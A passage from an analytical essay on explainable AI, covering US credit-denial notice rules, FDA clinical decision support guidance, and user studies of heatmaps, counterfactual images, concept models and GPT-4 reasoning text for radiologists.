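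The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The European position is nearly the reverse. The person should learn how the company used the data, so a notice that complies with US law could fall short in Europe.

The CFPB used to have guidance on how these duties apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately and specifically reflect their own. The law firm Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) argued that the CFPB had gone beyond existing law, had consulted nobody, and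 was hostile to new technology.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*, but this did not repeal the regulation. Under an appendix to the Federal Reserve's parallel version of Regulation B, reproduced by CustomsMobile, ticking the closest reason on the form is still insufficient if it isn't the factor the lender used. Covington's objection seems weak on that point at least, because the circular largely repeated the existing text. The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the statement of reasons.

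A lender could use a neural network and still comply, provided it can identify the real reasons for its decision. A chart or heatmap from a post hoc method is only a possible source of the reasons given in the notice. If the method misrepresents how the network reached the decision, the reasons the lender copies from it will be wrong.

### One refused loan, three explanations

Suppose a lender's model awards points for four factors and requires a total of 60. An applicant gets 52. The lender also knows the average points of people who only just passed and of all applicants.

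| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 8 | 20 | 21 |
| Income | 14 | 16 | 22 |
| Existing debts | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Time at address | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 52 | 61 | 71 |

The applicant's file shows three missed payments, but two of them belong to somebody else. With the correct record, the applicant would have received 18 points for this factor and passed with 62.

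The lender first sends a chart of feature importances. Each bar shows how far the applicant's points for one factor differ from the average of all applicants: 13 for missed payments, 8 for income, 7 for time at address and 5 for debts. The applicant learns which factors mattered most, but not whether each one raised or lowered the score, so time at address looks like the third main problem even though it helped the applicant. The chart also doesn't show how many missed payments the lender had on file. A suspicious applicant might ask, but nothing on the chart points to an error.

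A list of principal reasons comes next. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender can choose the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short compared with people who just passed, or compared with all applicants. If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces "missed payments" (12 points short) and "existing debts" (3), while the second produces "missed payments" (13) and "income" (8). Both lists are lawful and accurate. They differ because the comparison group differs, just as integrated gradients can give different results with different baselines.

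The list is more useful than the chart for challenging the decision because it is the lender's own statement of its reasons, and the applicant can hold the lender to it. If the model had penalised something improper, such as the applicant's religion, and this had been a principal reason for the decision, the lender would have had to list it. The applicant can also use the list to see which record to check for the error, though the list still doesn't include the number three.

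Finally, the lender writes, "With one missed payment on file instead of three, we would have approved the loan." The applicant can see the mistake at once, prove it, and argue that the correct record leads to approval. Of the three explanations, this one best helps the applicant correct the record and challenge the decision.

The lender could just as truthfully have written that the loan would have been approved with €600 more monthly income, if that would have earned the missing 8 points. The applicant would then know what to aim for and would never learn about the false record. A counterfactual explanation can also leave out an improper factor entirely, as long as changing some other factor would have reversed the result. (How well people understand and use such statements is a matter for user studies.)

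The most useful letter would give the principal reasons, the data the lender had on file, and at least one change to the main reason that would have altered the result. It would still be short enough to read. It would give the applicant the facts needed to correct the record, and an importance chart would add little to it.

The rest of the law also affects what a challenge can achieve. Cooley reports that the 2026 amendment removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. That test let applicants object to a neutral-looking factor because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. An applicant who now learns that time at address counted, and suspects that it has this effect, has lost one argument the information might have supported.

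### Software whose basis a clinician can review

In US medicine, explanations help determine whether some software needs regulatory oversight. Congress excluded decision-support software that meets four criteria from the definition of a medical device. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January.

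The fourth criterion is irrelevant to a chest X-ray heatmap, because software that analyses a medical image fails the first criterion and remains a device, however well its output is explained. The FDA contrasts two programs that draft a radiology report with a suggested diagnosis. Such a program can fall outside device regulation if it works from the findings a radiologist has written down, but not if it analyses the image itself.

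An attention map over written patient records is a more realistic candidate, but it would supply only a small part of what the FDA recommends. The FDA recommends that the developer describe in plain language what information the software needs, how it reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on, and how it performed in clinical studies. The professional should be able to judge whether those data represent their own patients. For each patient, the software should also report relevant facts and gaps, such as missing or corrupted values. An attention map highlights words in a doctor's notes but doesn't show how the software's logic applied to the patient. The FDA adds that it helps to see this clearly, for example by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a guideline.

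The FDA doesn't accept that a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation for a critical, urgent decision, because they have too little time and are more prone to automation bias. An explanation that is sufficient for a less urgent decision may therefore not be enough in an emergency.

### Explanations or evidence of performance

The FDA's version of a "basis" includes test results, which some researchers think should take priority over explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions to doctors or patients. They recommend thorough testing, including at other hospitals, and warn against requiring explainability for clinical use. They still think explanations can help developers find faults.

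The evidence on heatmaps supports much of this. In the *JAMA* trial, heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased models. A duty to display heatmaps could do damage if a hospital treated them as a substitute for testing. Tests can also reveal disparities that no single explanation can, such as a model wrongly refusing 4% of one group and 12% of another. And they don't depend on each patient or borrower having the time and knowledge to uncover a fault.

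Defenders of explanation duties can reply that a good average doesn't help someone who received a wrong decision. If a lender handles 10,000 applications and gets 95% right, a test can show that about 500 decisions are wrong, but not that they include the one about the applicant whose record wrongly lists two missed payments. Tests can also miss shortcuts, as DeGrave and colleagues warned.

The two sides often discuss different explanations for different people. Ghassemi and colleagues ask whether a doctor can use a post hoc explanation to judge a model's answer, while the Court of Justice considered whether a customer could contest a refusal. The Court asked for the principles actually applied, which need not come from a heatmap. Test results deserve more weight than visual explanations for image software in hospitals, but they can't replace the reasons for refusing a loan, because the borrower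 needs to know what the lender had on file.

A lender, too, can satisfy a customer with a false reason, like the bank in Martens and colleagues' example. A duty to explain therefore protects people only if somebody can check the explanation against the model. Rudin's proposal to use understandable models for high-stakes decisions would make that check much easier. With a points table like the one above, an auditor can recalculate the score by hand, and the reasons come directly from the calculation. Such a table is harder to build for an X-ray, because the inputs are millions of pixels and no single pixel means anything to a patient.

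## What people need from an explanation and which kinds supply it

A letter or a heatmap can satisfy a legal duty and still be useless to the person who reads it. Testing it on readers would show whether it helps them, but researchers who propose new explanation methods seldom do this. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count the papers that had. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the research database Scopus, searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and read the 253 papers that matched. Only 128 of these, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

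The true share is almost certainly higher, because Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers and their search phrases did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of test. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that about one in five involved real users. By either count, most methods reach readers without having been tested on people.

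Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers omitted the number of participants, and in many others students tested tools meant for doctors or pilots. Some researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, which measures plausibility at best.

### What users ask for

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The users ranged from beginners to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who develop it. In a questionnaire, they said they were curious about nearly every aspect of the app's AI, but many said they would make very little effort to find out more.

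All 20 participants wanted information that would help them identify the bird correctly. Eight asked to see how confident the app was. Others wanted to know when it tends to fail, or which part of a recording contained the bird it had named, so that they could listen again. After seeing some explanations, 14 said they would use them to learn to identify birds themselves, and a few hoped to learn how to take photographs that would make it easier for the app to identify the bird.

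Those explanations were mock-ups of four kinds, shown with one correct and two incorrect identifications. Ten people found the heatmaps too coarse or uninformative, often because the colour covered the bird. Fourteen picked prototype explanations as a favourite. These draw boxes around parts of the user's bird and match each to a similar part of a known bird. The researchers had no access to Merlin's AI, so the mock-ups did not show how it works. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what people want, but not of whether any of these explanations would help them.

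*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, by Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), gives developers a checklist based on what clinicians want from an explanation. Clinicians rate three of its 14 items on four-point scales: whether an explanation is relevant to the task, whether it agrees with clinical reasoning, and whether they can act on it. For example, a long hospital stay may predict that a patient will get worse, but a clinician can't do anything about the days that have already passed.

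The checklist's recommended way to check that an explanation is correct is to compare the highlighted area with the area known to be medically relevant, as Saporta and colleagues did with radiologists' outlines. A heatmap that looks plausible but doesn't reflect what the model relied on could score well on this item and on agreement with clinical reasoning, so developers also need a separate test of faithfulness.

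The interviews and the checklist both suggest that an explanation supports a decision if readers can check it against something they know and will act differently depending on what they find. One Merlin user would reject an identification if the explanation mentioned red feathers and the photograph showed none. A heatmap that covers the whole bird gives readers nothing to check. They can easily check the long hospital stay, but the result wouldn't affect what they do.

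### Counterfactual images

A heatmap leaves readers to guess what the model detected in a coloured region, but a counterfactual image shows them. Software alters a patient's X-ray until the classifier's output changes, and the reader compares the two versions. If the only difference is that a hazy area has disappeared, the haze probably affected the original classification.

For *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained two image generators, one that makes healthy lungs look as if they have pneumonia and one that does the reverse. The training rewards realistic images, and it discourages unnecessary changes by requiring that the second generator can turn the first one's image back into the original. It also penalises images that fail to change the classifier's answer. For an X-ray that should become healthy, the penalty is

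(p(pneumonia) − 0)² + (p(healthy) − 1)²

If the classifier still gives the altered image a 0.3 probability of pneumonia, the penalty is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. With this penalty, 94.7% of the altered images changed the classifier's answer, compared with 37.8% without it.

Mertes and colleagues then tested the images on people recruited online and analysed the results of 118, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person saw either counterfactual images, LIME heatmaps or LRP heatmaps for 12 X-rays, half of which the classifier had got wrong, and predicted the classifier's answers. The counterfactual group did far better. If the scores followed a bell curve, its average member would have beaten about 93% of the people in either heatmap group. This group also described what the classifier looked for more accurately, while people shown heatmaps often named organs such as the heart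 or spine.

The prediction result probably overstates how much people learned about the classifier. Participants saw an explanation of the same X-ray result they had to predict, and the classifier nearly always gives the opposite answer for a counterfactual image. If the lungs looked clearer in the altered version, participants could infer that the classifier had said "pneumonia" for the original. Colin and colleagues withheld heatmaps for test images to avoid giving such clues. The better descriptions are stronger evidence that people understood the classifier, because participants had to explain in their own words what it used.

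In their review of medical imaging studies, Ud Din and colleagues call this the most rigorous evaluation they found. They note that the 118 participants were not experts, but still include them all in their total of 861 clinicians. Trust was significantly higher with counterfactual images than with LRP heatmaps, but not significantly higher than with LIME heatmaps, although Ud Din and colleagues write that counterfactual images beat both on every measure, including trust.

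There is much less evidence from doctors. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 predictions on a five-point scale. Compared with traditional heatmaps, counterfactual images raised their confidence by 0.15 points when the model had correctly reported a finding and by 0.04 when it had reported one wrongly. The difference is in the right direction, but it is tiny and comes from only two people. In *MiMICRI* (2024), altered heart scans helped medical experts reason about a model, but some of the scans were not clinically plausible.

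A generator can also make changes that don't affect the classifier's answer. Suppose the generator has learned that pneumonia patients often have tubes in their chests, so it removes a tube along with the haze. The classifier's answer changes only because the haze is gone, but the reader may conclude that the tube mattered too. To check whether it did, a developer has to put the tube back into the altered image and run the classifier again.

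How software chooses its edits to an image also matters. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021) reports that edited images helped people predict whether a system would answer correctly, but gave no significant benefit when software used the system's attention weights to choose which objects to remove.

Understanding a system better does not always help people judge when to trust it. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), people who saw counterfactual images scored 1.65 on average in a test of how well they understood the strategies of AI agents, compared with 0.8 for those who saw none. The people who saw the images did no better in a separate test of whether they trusted the right agents.

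### Similar cases and opposing arguments

Doctors often reason by comparing a patient with earlier ones, and software can help by finding scans that resemble the patient's and showing their confirmed diagnoses. One way to find similar scans is to compare the activations that each scan produces in a neural network. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 16 clinicians in which similar cases raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%, with specialists benefiting most.

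Another format, called "judicial", gives the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ten clinicians diagnosed more accurately with it than with a single AI answer, and were better at judging when to trust the AI. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that both formats work because doctors have to weigh alternatives instead of passively looking at a coloured region. This is plausible, but the two studies had only 26 participants in total.

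Doctors can use a similar case even if they know nothing about the model, because they can compare the new scan with that of an earlier patient whose diagnosis is known. But the case may not show why the model gave its answer. If the model relies on a marker that one hospital puts on its scans, the scans it treats as most similar may all come from that hospital, and a doctor comparing the lungs might not notice.

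Merlin users found example photographs easy to understand but vague, because they did not show which features had mattered. One user worried that the photographs would mislead beginners when two species differ only slightly. Explanations that give one argument on each side can make a clear case look doubtful, particularly if the software writes equally fluently about both.

### Concepts with names

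Concept-based explanations describe a model's answer in terms such as "haze" or "fluid". In a concept bottleneck model, the network first scores each concept and then calculates its answer from those scores. Suppose that a positive result means pneumonia and that the formula is

4 × haze + 1 × fluid − 1

If the network scores haze at 0.9 and fluid at 0.1, the result is 3.6 + 0.1 − 1 = 2.7. A radiologist who sees no haze on the X-ray can change that score to 0, and the result becomes −0.9. This lets the radiologist check a specific claim about the patient and correct the answer, which a heatmap doesn't allow.

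In the largest study of concept-based explanations in the review, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used them with pregnancy ultrasound scans. The clinicians rated explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality as useful in 75% of cases, but this doesn't show that their decisions improved. For prostate MRI, a study of seven radiologists found that interactive concept-based explanations improved how accurately they scored the scans. Another study, of ten radiologists, found that heatmaps and similar methods did not help them detect lesions. The studies had different designs, so the kind of explanation may not be the reason their results differed.

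People may not check a concept even when an explanation names it. Six clinicians who saw concept scores and prototypes became more confident in the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. The names also have to suit the reader. Merlin users who knew about birds found "white body" too general, and the numbers attached to each concept confused several people.

The model is also limited to the concepts on the developer's list. If the list doesn't include a collapsed lung, the model can't report one, however obvious it is on the X-ray.

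### Models people can read

Rudin's alternative is to build a model that needs no separate explanation. She argues that for data with meaningful categories, such as income and missed payments, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. If so, a lender has little reason to use a neural network and then try to explain it.

The main objection to methods described as explainable by design is that readers may still not understand them. Suh and colleagues found papers in which researchers had used this description to justify skipping human tests. They argue that these methods need testing too, because experts can greatly overestimate how well they understand even systems they helped create. People may be able to read a model with five rules but not one with 500. Asking them to predict the model's output, known as forward simulation, can show where a particular group stops being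 able to follow it.

This objection makes testing necessary, but it doesn't weaken the case for simple models in lending, where a short points table is often possible. For images, the closest equivalent is a prototype model, which classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. The boxes that Merlin users liked imitated this kind of model. People can see which two parts the model matched, but they still have to guess whether it matched them by colour, shape or texture.

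### Confidence and track record

The confidence display that eight Merlin users asked for could help them see when to look more closely at an answer, although it doesn't explain the answer. For that, the confidence has to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. A developer can check this by counting correct answers. If 150 of 200 answers given with 90% confidence were correct, the system's accuracy for those answers was 75%, and the display should be corrected.

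An uncorrected confidence percentage can be badly misleading. The pneumonia classifier that Mertes and colleagues used was right 91.7% of the time, and its confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%. When they selected X-rays for their experiment, they found both missed pneumonia and false alarms for which its confidence rounded to 100%.

A track record shows how often the system has been right on comparable cases, such as X-rays taken with a portable machine. Users can compare it with their own experience and decide to seek a second opinion on the kinds of case where the system does badly. But a track record doesn't reveal that the system relies on a shortcut if the shortcut works on all the cases the developer counted. Brankovic and colleagues warn that details about uncertainty can overload clinicians who are short of time.

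It is hard to say how much confidence scores improve decisions. Rainey and colleagues, for example, showed radiographers the AI's answer and its confidence together, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the confidence score from that of the answer.

### Written reasoning from a language model

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which can name things that a heatmap doesn't. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each diagnosed the same 20 published cases, which combined a short patient description with CT or MRI images. The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI and the rest to see one of three kinds of text from GPT-4, which is now an old model.

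| Text from GPT-4 | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). This is one of the larger benefits reported for an explanation. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when the model was wrong.

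Their own figures barely support that interpretation. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the plain diagnosis followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. So the reasoning did not help them reject wrong diagnoses more often. Radiologists who saw the list of five did worst, following a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time.

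Part of the advantage came from better answers. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate, by 5 points, or one case in 20. Radiologists followed about 90% of its correct diagnoses, so they got about 90% of those cases right. When it was wrong, they followed it about 30% of the time, so they can't have been right in more than about 70% of cases. One more correct diagnosis from GPT-4 would therefore raise their average accuracy by between

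(0.9 − 0.7) / 20 = 1 point and (0.9 − 0) / 20 = 4.5 points

That could account for much of the 7.2-point difference, but probably not all of it. Step-by-step reasoning still had a significant advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. However, its advantage over the plain diagnosis was no longer significant in another analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar factors.

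In another analysis, the researchers included only cases in which all three kinds of text were right or all three were wrong. In these cases, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage: radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with it and 95.8% with the list of five. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this analysis leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference. But it also leaves out those in which one group received a better diagnosis than another.

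When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis, radiologists followed it about as often when its step-by-step reasoning contained errors (94.0%) as when the reasoning was correct (90.8%). If they had been checking each step carefully, the errors should have made them more hesitant. The amount of detail in the explanations may have been part of what persuaded them.

### Plausible text and real reasons

When a model gives a correct diagnosis with faulty reasoning, it may have reasoned badly and been lucky, in which case the text could still be faithful to how it reasoned. Or it may have reached the diagnosis in some other way, and the text is a plausible story. Radiologists can't tell which from reading the text, and the 94.0% figure shows how readily they accepted such diagnoses.

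The risk is greatest when a model answers first and explains afterwards. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, warn that this tends to make models invent their explanations. They trained language models to write a compact record of their intermediate decisions, then use that record to produce the answer and the explanation separately, so that neither could influence the other. The models had to imitate simple classifiers such as decision trees, so the researchers knew the right explanation.

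In these tests, the answers and explanations agreed closely, and the models often copied decisions directly from the record. This is encouraging, but a diagnosis involves far more than a small decision tree. Agreement alone is also weak evidence, because a model could write a record that fits an answer it has already computed. As with words, attention heads and patches of lung, a better test is to change the record and see whether the answer changes. If a developer replaces "haze in the lower right lung" with "clear lungs" and the model still answers "pneumonia", that step probably did not affect the answer.

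A text explanation can be useful to a radiologist even if it misstates how the model reached its decision. If the text says "there is fluid at the base of the left lung", the radiologist can check this against the scan. If the fluid is there, it counts as evidence whatever led the model to mention it. But the sentence doesn't show that the model used the fluid rather than a hospital's marker.
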